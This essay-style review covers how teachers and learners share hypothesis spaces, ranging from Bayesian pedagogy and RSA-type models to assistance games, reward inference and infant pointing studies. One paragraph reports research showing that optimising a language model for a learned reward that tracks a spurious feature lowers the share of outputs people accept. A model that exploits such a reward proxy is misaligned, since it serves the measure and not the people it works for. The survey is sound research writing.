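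The 18 students who taught did much as the model predicted. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they marked inside a rectangle were in its corner regions, and 97% of those they marked outside were in the band closest to its edge. Students tended to draw rectangles with the two points in the corners if they believed that a teacher had chosen the points, but not if they had chosen the points themselves.

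People can evidently make this kind of inference when they know what the lesson is about. Everyone in the experiment knew that the answer was a rectangle and had seen the rectangles before guessing one. Shafto and colleagues arranged this to control what people knew beforehand. But a learner who thought the teacher might be showing a straight line would find the same two points just as helpful, since they could be the ends of the line.

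### One meaning the teacher overlooked

A small example shows what happens when the lists differ. A teacher has a blue cube, a blue ball and a red cube, and can show only one of them. She wants to teach a word that means "blue", and she thinks the learner is choosing between "blue" and "cube". The blue ball then seems to be the perfect example, because it rules out "cube". But the learner also thinks that the word could mean "ball". In the learner's table, 1 means that an object fits a meaning and 0 means that it doesn't:

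| | "blue" | "cube" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue ball | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cube | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A literal learner with equal priors sees the blue ball, rules out "cube" and gives "blue" and "ball" a probability of one half each. The learner is reasonably unsure and might ask for another example.

A pragmatic learner also asks what the teacher would have shown for each meaning. For "ball", she had only the blue ball to show. For "blue", she could have shown either blue object. Each would have left a literal learner at one half, so she would have picked the ball only half the time. Therefore

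$$P(\text{“ball”}\mid\text{blue ball})=\frac{1}{1+1/2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The pragmatic learner now favours the wrong meaning. With further rounds of reasoning, the probability of "ball" rises to 0.74, then 0.78, and eventually approaches 1.

The learner has reasoned correctly from the false assumption that the teacher knew about "ball". If she had, she would have done better to show the blue cube for "blue", as the learner expects. When both consider all three meanings, the same rounds of reasoning lead to a perfect code, in which the blue cube stands for "blue", the red cube for "cube" and the blue ball for "ball". The average chance of success rises to 1, from 0.58 for a literal learner whose teacher picks at random among the objects that fit. Pragmatic reasoning therefore works very well when the teacher and learner share a list of meanings, but very badly when the teacher's list is missing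 one.

Pragmatic reasoning doesn't always make a mismatch worse. If the learner's extra meaning had been "toy", which fits all three objects, one round of pragmatic reasoning would have raised the probability of "blue" from 0.5 to 0.62, because a teacher of "toy" would have had more objects to choose from. The harm in the original example arises because the teacher overlooked a narrower meaning. The learner's first step towards "ball" also requires very little reasoning about the teacher's mind. A learner who assumed only that the teacher had picked at random among the objects the word applies to would also give "ball" a probability of two thirds, since "ball" applies to one object and "blue" to two. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) raises the related worry that wrongly labelled examples could particularly harm learners who expect a teacher to be helpful.

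### Why two agents reduce to one

The teacher and the pragmatic learner could each have predicted the other perfectly if they had started from the same table. In *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto (2023) prove the stronger result that, in models of this kind, a teacher and learner with a shared table and shared priors are solving a single problem, and there is "effectively only one agent".

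The proof uses a general version of the model that Wang and colleagues published in 2020, in which teacher and learner each look for a communication plan. A plan is a joint probability distribution over data and hypotheses, so it specifies how often each example should go with each meaning. Let $M(d,h)$ be an entry in the shared table, $r(d)$ the total of its row and $k(h)$ the total of its column. Teacher and learner both prefer plans with a low average cost. For the teacher, the cost of pairing $d$ with $h$ depends on how strongly $d$ points to $h$. For the learner, it depends on how strongly $h$ points to $d$:

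$$\text{teacher: } -\log\frac{M(d,h)}{r(d)}=-\log M(d,h)+\log r(d)$$

$$\text{learner: } -\log\frac{M(d,h)}{k(h)}=-\log M(d,h)+\log k(h)$$

The teacher's and learner's costs differ only by a constant for each row or column. The shared priors already fix how often each example and each hypothesis comes up overall, so these constants add the same amount to the total cost of every allowed plan and cannot change which plan has the lowest total cost. The teacher and learner therefore arrive at the same plan, and either could have worked it out alone.

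Hao and colleagues apply this result to a large family of earlier models, including RSA, the teaching model of Shafto and colleagues, and machine teaching. In machine teaching, a computer designs the best training examples for a learner. Zhu's *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) describes such a teacher as "almost omnipotent", since it knows the learner's hypothesis space and how the learner will respond to any data. Hao and colleagues hold that assuming this much shared knowledge removes the main difficulty of communication.

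They want to allow for less, so they define common ground as a pair of sets of communication plans, one for the teacher and one for the learner. Each set contains the plans its owner could adopt, given what they know and what they assume about the other. The teacher's plans must respect her prior over hypotheses, and the learner's must respect the learner's prior over data. The sets are smaller when the two assume more about each other. If the sets overlap, the teacher and learner can settle on the same plan; otherwise, their plans can only be close.

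The two then look for the pair of plans with the lowest cost:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\mid\pi_L)+(\varepsilon-1)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\mid\mu_L\otimes\nu_T)+\delta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_T\mid\mu_L)$$

$\pi_T$ and $\pi_L$ are the two plans, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term penalises disagreement between the plans. The second measures how much the teacher's examples depend on what she means, by comparing her plan with one in which they don't depend on it. The last penalises a teacher who shows examples more or less often than the learner expects.

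What happens when the agents know each other's priors and nothing else depends on $\varepsilon$:

- **Above 1**, the best plan is useless. The teacher chooses examples in the same way whatever she means, and the learner draws the same conclusion from all of them.
- **At exactly 1**, any plan they agree on is as good as any other, including the useless one.
- **Below 1**, the cost favours examples that depend on the meaning. But with uniform priors, nothing in it favours one informative plan over the same plan with the meanings swapped.

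Sally and Joe had the same problem with their four buttons. Agents need more than knowledge of each other's priors to settle on an informative plan. In this model, they also rely on the smaller sets of plans that make up their common ground.

Hao and colleagues call the question of how the agents come to have their common ground an "important independent and antecedent problem", which their model does not solve. As a description of how the model works, that is close to premise 5 of the presupposition argument, but it doesn't rule out that some other kind of inference could produce common ground. Even the weaker common ground assumes that both agents' plans cover the same list of data and hypotheses. A modeller could represent the teacher who overlooked "ball" by giving that meaning a probability of zero in the teacher's prior, but would first have to think of "ball".

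### Teachers who were sure they had taught well

In *When teaching breaks down*, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018) looked at what happens when real teachers don't know what their learners will consider. They recruited 20 teachers and 200 learners online and showed them pictures of a machine with five blocks, A to E. The machine lit up whenever B and E were both on top of it, and the other blocks made no difference. The teachers knew this rule and had to choose 3 to 20 examples for someone who knew nothing about the machine.

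The teachers seem to have made an effort, choosing 8.2 examples on average. They rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7 on average, and nobody rated it below 5. Ten learners then saw each teacher's examples, predicted what the machine would do for all 31 combinations of blocks and explained how it worked.

Only half the learners made one mistake or none. The others got 70.6% of the predictions right on average, so most had learned something. Of the 200 explanations, 104 gave the correct rule and 9 were uninformative. Another 42 described a combination of blocks but got the combination wrong. The remaining 45 were about something else. Some learners thought the distance between the blocks mattered, for example, or that the letters on the machine had to spell an English word.

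To find out whether the examples were to blame, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a simulated learner based on the equations of Shafto and colleagues. They counted a lesson as successful if the simulated learner gave the correct rule a probability of more than 95%. The first hypothesis space had 30 rules involving one or two blocks, such as "B", "B and E" or "B or E". The second had 120 and allowed rules that mix "and" with "or", such as "B, together with either E or C". They also ran a version of the learner that checked only which rules fitted the examples, without assuming that a teacher had chosen them:

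| Simulated learner | 30 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes a helpful teacher | 15 of 20 teachers succeed | 5 of 20 |
| Checks only which rules fit | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Assuming that the teacher was helpful led to two or three more successful lessons, while using the longer list of rules led to ten or eleven fewer. In this task, then, the hypothesis space mattered far more than reasoning about the teacher. Unlike in the blue-ball example, that reasoning did no harm in the larger space. No other rule ever ranked above the correct one, but the examples were consistent with too many rules.

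Neither space contained rules about spacing or spelling, so the simulation could not reproduce the strangest mistakes. Aboody and colleagues addressed these mistakes in a second study, in which another 200 learners saw how two other machines worked before seeing the same examples from the same teachers. One needed a particular block out of three, and the other needed three particular blocks out of six. 75% of learners then gave the correct rule, up from 52%, and the average score on the predictions was 92%. Explanations about the wrong kind of thing fell from 45 to 7, while those that named the wrong combination fell only from 42 to 39.

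This is good evidence that many of the original learners failed because they didn't know which features mattered. They could have tried to work that out by asking why a helpful teacher would choose these examples, but many evidently didn't manage to. Most of the effect came from two machines that the experimenters had chosen to show them.

The second machine, which needed three blocks at once, may also have helped by making "B and E" seem more plausible. Adults often fail to learn rules that require two causes together, even when the evidence supports such a rule, as Rett, Bonawitz and colleagues discuss in *I Never Even Considered That!* Some learners in the first study may therefore have had the right kind of rule on their list but thought it unlikely, in which case part of the mismatch was in the priors.

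Aboody and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real learners probably think of hypotheses as they go along instead of starting with a complete list. The online format may also have prevented teachers from giving examples they would have given in person. The results don't show whether the teachers failed to think of the other hypotheses or dismissed them as unlikely. The subtitle of the journal version, *When Naïve Pedagogy Breaks Down* (2023), is broader, describing adults as misrepresenting learners' "beliefs" instead of their "hypothesis spaces", as in 2018.

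### Teachers who allow for the learner's limits

An obvious remedy is for the teacher to find out more about the learner. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024) reports two experiments with 312 adults in which teachers took account of what learners already knew and changed their examples in response to feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples didn't fit their background knowledge. In the blue-ball lesson, if the learner said the word might mean "ball", the teacher would probably pick up the blue cube.

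Feedback helps less if the learner doesn't realise that something has gone wrong, or if the teacher doesn't notice. Aboody and colleagues describe a study by Chi and colleagues in which college students tutored eighth-graders about the circulatory system for up to two hours. The tutors could ask questions throughout, but they still overestimated what their pupils knew and overlooked some of their misconceptions.

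Teachers can also watch the learner first, but they have to interpret what they see. In one simulation from *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), a learner was looking for a purple goal and could see only a small area around itself. A teacher with an inaccurate model of how such learners move concluded that it wanted the yellow goal and could see everything, and after ten moves would have chosen an unhelpful demonstration. A second teacher started with a more accurate model of the learner's behaviour, so although it was still unsure about the goal, it was right about how far the learner could see and would have chosen a demonstration that worked reasonably well for several goals.

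Teachers can also choose examples that leave little room for misunderstanding. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), people made necklaces to teach short patterns that a learner could reuse in new ones. The 151 participants in the first experiment chose simpler necklaces than chance would predict. A model that gives more weight to examples with fewer alternative interpretations reproduced this tendency. In a second experiment with 295 people, simplicity helped learners, but they did best with necklaces that human teachers had made. Human teachers apparently know something about learners that is missing from the standard equations. This is some reason for optimism about premise 4, since people may share more than modellers have written down.

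Other recent models give the teacher an accurate description of the learner's weaknesses. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026), learners sometimes misjudge whether an example fits a concept. A naive teacher picks examples that would leave an error-free learner with only the right concept. Better teachers know how often the learner makes mistakes and plan for them, for instance by giving more examples. For one kind of cautious learner, extra examples can never reduce the chance of success, provided that the mistakes are equally likely for every concept and happen less than half the time. But the teacher has to know the error rates, just as a teacher in the older models has to know the hypotheses. (*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) analyses teachers who have only a noisy estimate of the learner's prior.)

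In *Rational Teachers Should 'Lie' to Bounded Students* (Ham, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026), the learner can change their beliefs only by a limited amount at a time. The simulated teacher must convey one of three geometries: Euclidean, Riemannian, or a general geometry that includes both. The teacher can say that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, to more, or to less. When the learner's capacity is very low, the teacher's best choice is "180 degrees" whichever geometry is true, although this is false in Riemannian geometry. As capacity increases, the teacher switches to true statements. In the older models, a teacher never says anything false, however limited the learner is.

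This result requires two changes to the older models. The teacher must no longer have a fixed tendency to use some statements more than others, and some mistakes must be worse than others. The modellers chose the penalties, assigning 0.5 to believing that space is Euclidean when it is Riemannian and 2 to the opposite mistake. Teacher and learner therefore depend on another assumption, about which errors matter.

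The false statement also works only if the learner takes it at face value. A pragmatic learner who knew that the teacher would say "180 degrees" regardless would learn nothing about which geometry was true.

The results so far come only from simulations, and the learner still chooses from a fixed list of geometries. Ham, Arumugam and colleagues point out that human teachers often try to change the list, by giving learners new concepts or ways of reasoning. Aboody and colleagues did something like this when they showed learners two other machines before the lesson.

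## What happens when the shared assumptions are false

No teacher and learner have exactly the same list of possible meanings or give each meaning the same probability. Pragmatic inference would almost never succeed if it needed a perfect match. Premise 4 of the presupposition argument requires only a rough match, and how rough it can be depends on what the teacher and learner disagree about.

### Small errors in a shared list

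The most reassuring results concern the communication plans that teacher and learner derive from their shared table, their prior over meanings and their prior over examples. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the best plan changes continuously with all three inputs, as long as every prior probability is above zero. So if the learner's copy of these inputs is slightly wrong, the learner's plan will differ from the teacher's, but the difference shrinks to zero as the errors do.

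If every entry in the table is above zero too, agents who discover a mismatch can correct the old plan instead of working out a new one. In simulations, this shortcut worked very well for errors in the table and modestly for errors in the priors. But agents can use it only if they know how their inputs differ, and a learner who knew that would already have solved most of the problem.

In the same simulations, agents who reasoned until nothing changed did better than agents who stopped after one round. Wang and colleagues used tables with 100 examples and 100 meanings, and changed 3% of the entries at random. In the blue-ball lesson, however, each further round made the learner more certain of the wrong meaning. The results probably differ because the simulated agents disagreed about scattered entries in a table they otherwise shared, while the teacher of "blue" had left out a whole column.

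A continuous change can still be steep, and Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, point out that the plan can move by more than any fixed multiple of the error. Suppose a teacher has a blue cube, which fits both "blue" and "cube", and a blue ball, which fits only "blue". The best plan is to show the cube for "cube" and the ball for "blue". Now suppose the learner thinks the ball could just about pass for a cube and gives that pairing a fit of 0.01, where the teacher gives it 0. After all the rounds of reasoning, the learner's probability that the ball means "cube" is 0.09, nine times the original error. With a fit of 0.0001, the probability is about 0.01, a hundred times the error.

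Wang, Paranamana and Shafto give a similar comparison for three examples and three meanings. Raising one fit from 1 to 1.5 changed the plan by 0.034, but raising another from 0 to 0.5 changed it by 0.155. So disagreeing about whether an example could have a certain meaning can do more harm than disagreeing about how well it fits a meaning both people accept.

Agents who always choose the best option are even more fragile. Suppose there are two examples, A and B, and two meanings, "blue" and "cube". The teacher thinks A fits "blue" slightly better than "cube", by 0.51 to 0.49, and that B fits them the other way round. The learner has the same numbers swapped. If both act in proportion to these numbers, the learner is right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. If they first raise the numbers to the power of 100, so that they nearly always choose the better fit, the learner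 is right only 3.5% of the time, compared with 96% if their original numbers had matched. As the power grows without limit, the learner's accuracy falls to zero.

### Teaching over many rounds

An ordinary Bayesian learner who sees random examples will eventually reach the truth from any prior that gives the truth some probability. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) studies a teacher who instead chooses each example based on what the learner believes at that point. If the two use the same table and the teacher knows the learner's starting beliefs, the learner also reaches the truth, usually faster.

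A teacher who is wrong about what the learner believed at the start will keep track of beliefs the learner doesn't have. Once she is sure the learner has understood, she thinks she has nothing left to convey, so her choice of examples no longer depends on what she means. The learner doesn't know this and keeps interpreting the examples as evidence of her meaning. The learner's beliefs drift until they settle on one hypothesis, which may be the wrong one. On average, the chance of settling on the right one equals the probability the learner gave it when the teacher became sure.

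Based on simulations with three and four hypotheses, Wang, Wang and Shafto conjecture that the learner's chance of failure is at most the teacher's error about the learner's prior, divided by the probability she thought the learner assigned to the true hypothesis. If she thought that probability was one third and her error was 0.05, the learner would fail at most 15% of the time. That failure rate is tolerable, but further lessons wouldn't remove it.

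All these results vary the probabilities assigned to one shared list of hypotheses. They don't cover the teacher who overlooked "ball", because the continuity proof excludes priors of zero. If the learner has instead ruled out the correct meaning, no Bayesian learner can recover it, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. So premise 4's requirement on probabilities can be relaxed a fair amount, at least when neither teacher nor learner is too greedy, but the theorems give no reason to relax the requirement that they share a list.

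### Robots that treat actions as messages

The same question matters for robots that have to learn what a person wants. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot watches someone act and infers a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much that person values them. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a cooperative version, now often called an assistance game. The person and robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function, so the person has a reason to act in ways that help the robot learn it. Jaime Fisac and colleagues developed this into pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment, in which the person chooses actions partly to teach and the robot interprets them with that in mind.

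The definition of an assistance game includes a set of possible reward functions and a prior probability distribution over them, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac state that both players know this prior. The robot therefore knows which goals are possible but not which one the person has. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the designer still has to supply the prior, the actions and the states within which the robot is uncertain. It also questions whether people have a single utility function for the robot to find.

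### Which mistake costs less

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. Their opening example is very similar to the lawn example. A person stays on the pavement, and a robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, assigns a probability of two thirds to the grass being off limits. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, assigns a probability of one, which is unjustified if the person wasn't teaching.

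In Milli and Dragan's analysis, the literal robot responds as well as possible to a person who simply pursues the goal. A teacher acts with that literal robot in mind, and the pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to the teacher. Let $U$ be the shared payoff. Its first subscript shows whether the person teaches (T) or not (N), and its second whether the robot is pragmatic (P) or literal (L). Then

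$$U_{TP}\ge U_{TL}\ge U_{NL}\ge U_{NP}$$

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher, so the literal robot can't do better with that person.
2. A teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't teaching, because that is what Milli and Dragan require of a teacher.
3. The literal robot is the best response to someone who isn't teaching, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

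In any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with someone who isn't teaching.

The block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can illustrate the ranking. Two blocks are already stacked, and a person and a robot will each add one more. The finished shape will have either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Suppose people want the first shape a fifth of the time, and the robot knows this.

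A person who wants the other shape, and isn't thinking about the robot, is equally likely to start at the side or on top. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, its probability for the two-at-the-side shape rises only from 0.2 to 0.33, so it puts its own block on top. A teacher who wanted a block on top would put it there herself, since that leaves no doubt. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a block at the side as a request for another one beside it. With these numbers, the four pairs build the right shape this often:

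| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Person who doesn't | 80% | 60% |

The ranking holds, but which robot to build also depends on how many people teach. Here the pragmatic robot gains as much with a teacher as it loses with anyone else, so it is the better choice if more than half of the people teach.

Milli and Dragan then tried both robots on the routes that 60 people took in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. The robots had to guess which of eight possible reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

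When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one. Its poorer performance with people therefore came from how real teachers differed from the model. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teachers. In a simulated population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been the more accurate of the two, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified. This is one small task, but the model was good by the field's standards, and its parameters came from fitting this kind of behaviour.

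A more accurate model of people does not necessarily help a robot infer their goals. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixed model that predicted the demonstrations much better, but the robot did no better at guessing the rewards. They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still be a worse guide to goals. Their example has two goals and three actions. One action occurs only with the first goal, one only with the second, and one with either. The model with the right frequencies makes the nine observed actions four times as likely as a rival model does, but it gives the true goals behind those actions a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the rival.

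The example depends on a second mistake, which is that both models treat the goals as equally common, although six of the nine actions are aimed at the second goal. The rival's error happens to make up for this. With the right prior, the accurate model would also reach 0.148. The example still matters in practice because a designer who improves one assumption can't count on the others being right.

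Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply that accuracy isn't the only consideration. The literal robot can get stuck on the wrong shape because, if $b$ is its starting probability for the two-at-the-side shape, a block at the side can raise it to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

which stays below one half whenever $b$ is less than one third. The pragmatic robot lets a person get either shape, even if its model of people is inaccurate. That seems a good reason to prefer it for users who can learn how it interprets them, and a weaker one for users who don't know there is anything to learn. Their proof also covers only tasks in which signalling costs nothing.

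The signals in this task also come from a shared assumption about how a person would act if working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that this imagined person "serves as the implicit saliency model" for breaking ties. So the pragmatic robot does need something to do what the station clock did for Schelling's students. But this assumption is fairly modest, since any two agents who understand the task and expect ordinary goal-seeking might arrive at it.

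### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about what else the person could have done. In the main example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. A cheaper packet on the shelf has more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper hasn't noticed it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

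The robot's reasoning follows a standard formula. If $c$ is the person's choice, $C$ the set of options, $\theta$ a hypothesis about what they value and $r_\theta$ the resulting reward, then

$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta\,r_\theta(c'))}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Since the shopper noticed only one packet, the correct $C$ has one member. The formula then gives the purchase a probability of 1 whatever the shopper values, so the robot should learn nothing from it. Now let the robot put both packets in $C$, with $\beta=1$ and a reward of 2 for the packet that suits the shopper's taste and 0 for the other. Its probability that the shopper likes flashy packaging rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The robot has mistaken what stood out for what the shopper wanted.

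This robot is literal. It assumes only ordinary goal-seeking but still needs a list of alternatives, so premise 3 applies to more than pragmatic inference.

Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors into five classes and simulated each one 24 times in small grid worlds with lava. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot does, by the person's true reward, than it would have done with the right list. A negative value means that the wrong list happened to help. The average regrets were:

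| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best option is on both lists | Best option is only on the robot's list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves options out, adds none | 0.04 | Cannot happen |
| Adds options, leaves none out | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Does both | 0.00 | 2.06 |

In most runs the error made no difference to what the robot did. The average regret of 2.06 comes from a few runs that went very badly, the worst with a regret of nearly 25. This can happen when the person has only bad routes to choose from and the robot's list includes better routes but not the even worse ones. The person's choice is then the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot infers that the person likes long routes through lava.

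Errors that leave options out and errors that add them can cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if each of the two lists is equally likely to be the person's actual options or the assumed ones, and the person would choose the same thing from both. Real errors may not be so balanced. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites evidence that mismatches between what human teachers intend and how robots learn are systematic rather than random.

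Freedman and colleagues give an example of a systematic error. To most people a "goal" is where one stops, so their simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal square. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so it also considers a route that avoids the lava and never ends at the goal. The best route the person considers is long and crosses lava. When the person takes it, the robot forms very wrong beliefs about the rewards, with a regret of 0.666. Freedman and colleagues generally suggest giving the robot a long list of alternatives, but here the robot's list already included everything the person had considered, and the extra route misled it.

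### Noticing that something is missing

A robot that can't avoid these errors might at least detect them. In 2020 Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed that the robot estimate $\beta$ along with the goal. If someone keeps pushing a robot arm away from a laptop, but the robot's possible goals involve only distance from the table and path length, none of them makes the pushes look sensible. The robot therefore infers a low $\beta$ and learns little from the pushes, instead of adopting the least bad goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac appeal to the same idea when they leave out strange moves, such as placing a block far from the others. A robot that saw one would usually lose confidence and do nothing.

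This is an improvement because the robot doesn't need to know what it is missing. But it works only if the behaviour fits every available hypothesis badly. "Ball" fitted the blue ball perfectly, and a taste for flashy packaging explained the peanuts well. An unrestricted set of rewards makes detection even harder. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that, in a widely used model of noisy choice, any pattern of behaviour that gives every action a nonzero probability has some reward that explains it. The method will return a definite reward even for a person who doesn't choose that way, and that reward may not be the one the person has.

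Teachers can help by choosing a medium that depends less on what the learner notices. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used a cooperative teaching game to compare demonstrations with language when teacher and learner perceived different features. The mismatch harmed teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, though demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. One plausible reason is that a learner who can't see colour can't follow "take the blue ones" but can still see which objects to take in a demonstration. The learner may learn a rule that differs from the teacher's, but it could work nearly as well.

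The robot can also show the teacher what it has understood so far. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) reports that systems that do this get better results than systems that follow a fixed training procedure.

### Later work on false assumptions about people

Most of this work dates from 2019 and 2020. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) makes the trade-off more precise. It pairs each demonstration with an assumption about how the demonstration relates to the true reward. Assuming that the demonstrator acted perfectly leaves fewer possible rewards than assuming that they made some mistakes. A stronger assumption therefore rules out more rewards without any new data, but if it is false, it can rule out the true one. Assuming that a person is teaching carries the same kind of risk.

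The damage a false assumption does depends heavily on what the assumption is about. Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which errors the standard models of human behaviour can tolerate. They found that even a mild error about how a person weighs later rewards against sooner ones, or about how actions change the world, can make the inferred reward very wrong. So the continuity that Wang and colleagues proved for communication plans doesn't hold for every assumption in reward learning.

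*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more encouraging. When demonstrators' behaviour matches a reward close to the true one, perhaps because they are slightly mistaken about the task, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the demonstrators do, apart from the usual error from limited data. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the result covers only errors that amount to a small change in the reward. The method also needs demonstrators who don't always take the best action, because those who do reveal too little about how much better it is than the alternatives.

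Other recent work drops particular assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still finding out what works for them, whereas earlier methods assumed that a person's way of acting stayed fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person and the assistant improve over many rounds. In the long run, the pair can do about 63% as well as the best joint strategy, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. But both must follow suitable learning rules, so a person who learns differently would bring back the mismatch.

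Milli and Dragan's warning about prediction also has a counterpart in language model training. Developers often train a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgements. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats such a reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and a spurious feature that correlated with it in the data. In a simple example, the reward appears to predict people's judgements during training, but optimising for it lowers the share of outputs they would accept.

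The list of goals has changed most. Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which handles roughly $10^{400}$. With so many, a designer is much less likely to leave out the right one. But the goals still come from a distribution fixed in advance, and even a huge list could omit what the person cares about if it is built from the wrong features.

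In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot works out which features the teaching has left unclear, asks about them, and tells the person which features to attend to when answering. This is a direct way to create shared salience, since neither party has to guess what the other has noticed. However, the robot can ask only about features it already has.

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes goals in ordinary words during a conversation, rather than drawing on a fixed list, and the system revises their probabilities as it learns more. Across three kinds of task, tracking goals this way matched people's preferences better than relying on the conversation alone. The system can add a goal its designers didn't think of if the user mentions it, but otherwise the language model has to propose it unprompted.

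## What infants and children bring to communication

Designers decide which goals go on a robot's list, or at least which system will propose them, but nobody does this for a baby. Yet infants can interpret a pointing finger at about 14 months, when they know very few words, and children usually learn thousands of words before they start school. The developmental reply to the presupposition argument is that children read intentions before they share a language with anyone, so whatever they need to infer intentions must be available early.

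Infants probably do not bring the whole of Grice's reasoning to communication. According to Jacob's *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*, a post on the Cognition and Culture blog, a hearer arguably needs a fourth-order representation, a thought about a thought nested four deep, to grasp a speaker's communicative intention. Jacob leaves open whether infants can manage that, and even twelve-year-olds usually struggle with three levels.

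### Doing something together first

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues think that children start from joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and are both aware of doing so, and from the activities that grow out of it. *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures* (Liebal, Behne and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a parent who points at a child's backpack on the kitchen counter. If nothing has led up to this, the child will probably say "Huh?" If the parent has told her every day for two weeks to move the backpack, she will know what the gesture means.

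In one experiment, infants played with two adults in turn. With one adult, the infant did a puzzle until they found that the last piece was missing. With the other, the infant tidied objects into a basket. One of the adults then pointed at an orange cardboard triangle, which could have been the missing piece or one more thing to tidy, and said "Oh, there!" Most eighteen-month-olds put the triangle in the puzzle if their puzzle partner had pointed, and in the basket if their tidying partner had. Fourteen-month-olds responded the same way whichever adult had pointed.

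A second study used only the tidying game. Either the infant's partner or another familiar adult, who had not joined in, pointed at an extra object. Of 30 fourteen-month-olds, 11 tidied the object away when their partner pointed and 5 when the other adult did. Of 30 eighteen-month-olds, 14 did so for their partner and 8 for the other adult. No infant tidied it away only for the other adult, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the difference comes from only six infants in each age group, and more than half of each group didn't tidy the object away for either adult.

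Seeing a play partner may simply have reminded infants of the game. Liebal and colleagues reply that both adults were in the room whenever one of them pointed. That isn't decisive, because the infant was presumably attending to the adult who was pointing and calling the infant's name. They have a better reply based on a study by Moll and colleagues, in which an adult asked fourteen-month-olds for "it" without making clear which of three objects she meant. The infants gave her the one they had shared with her in a special way, but showed no such preference for an object they had only watched her explore by herself.

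These infants used common ground, and they needed it, because the gesture was the same whoever made it. They got it by joining in a game, without first having to work out what a remark meant. But they still had to see what kind of game it was. The objects in the basket differed in shape, colour and material, so an infant who thought the game was about one of those features would have had little reason to add the new object.

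### New to the speaker, or just new

Children could also use novelty to work out what a speaker means. Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello (1996) tested this in *The role of discourse novelty in early word learning*. Two-year-olds and two adults played with three nameless objects, and the children then played with a fourth while the adults were away. When the adults came back, they looked at all four objects in a clear box, showed excitement and said a new word. The children learned it as the name of the fourth object, which was new to the adults but not to the children. Akhtar and colleagues concluded that two-year-olds judge novelty from the speaker's point of view.

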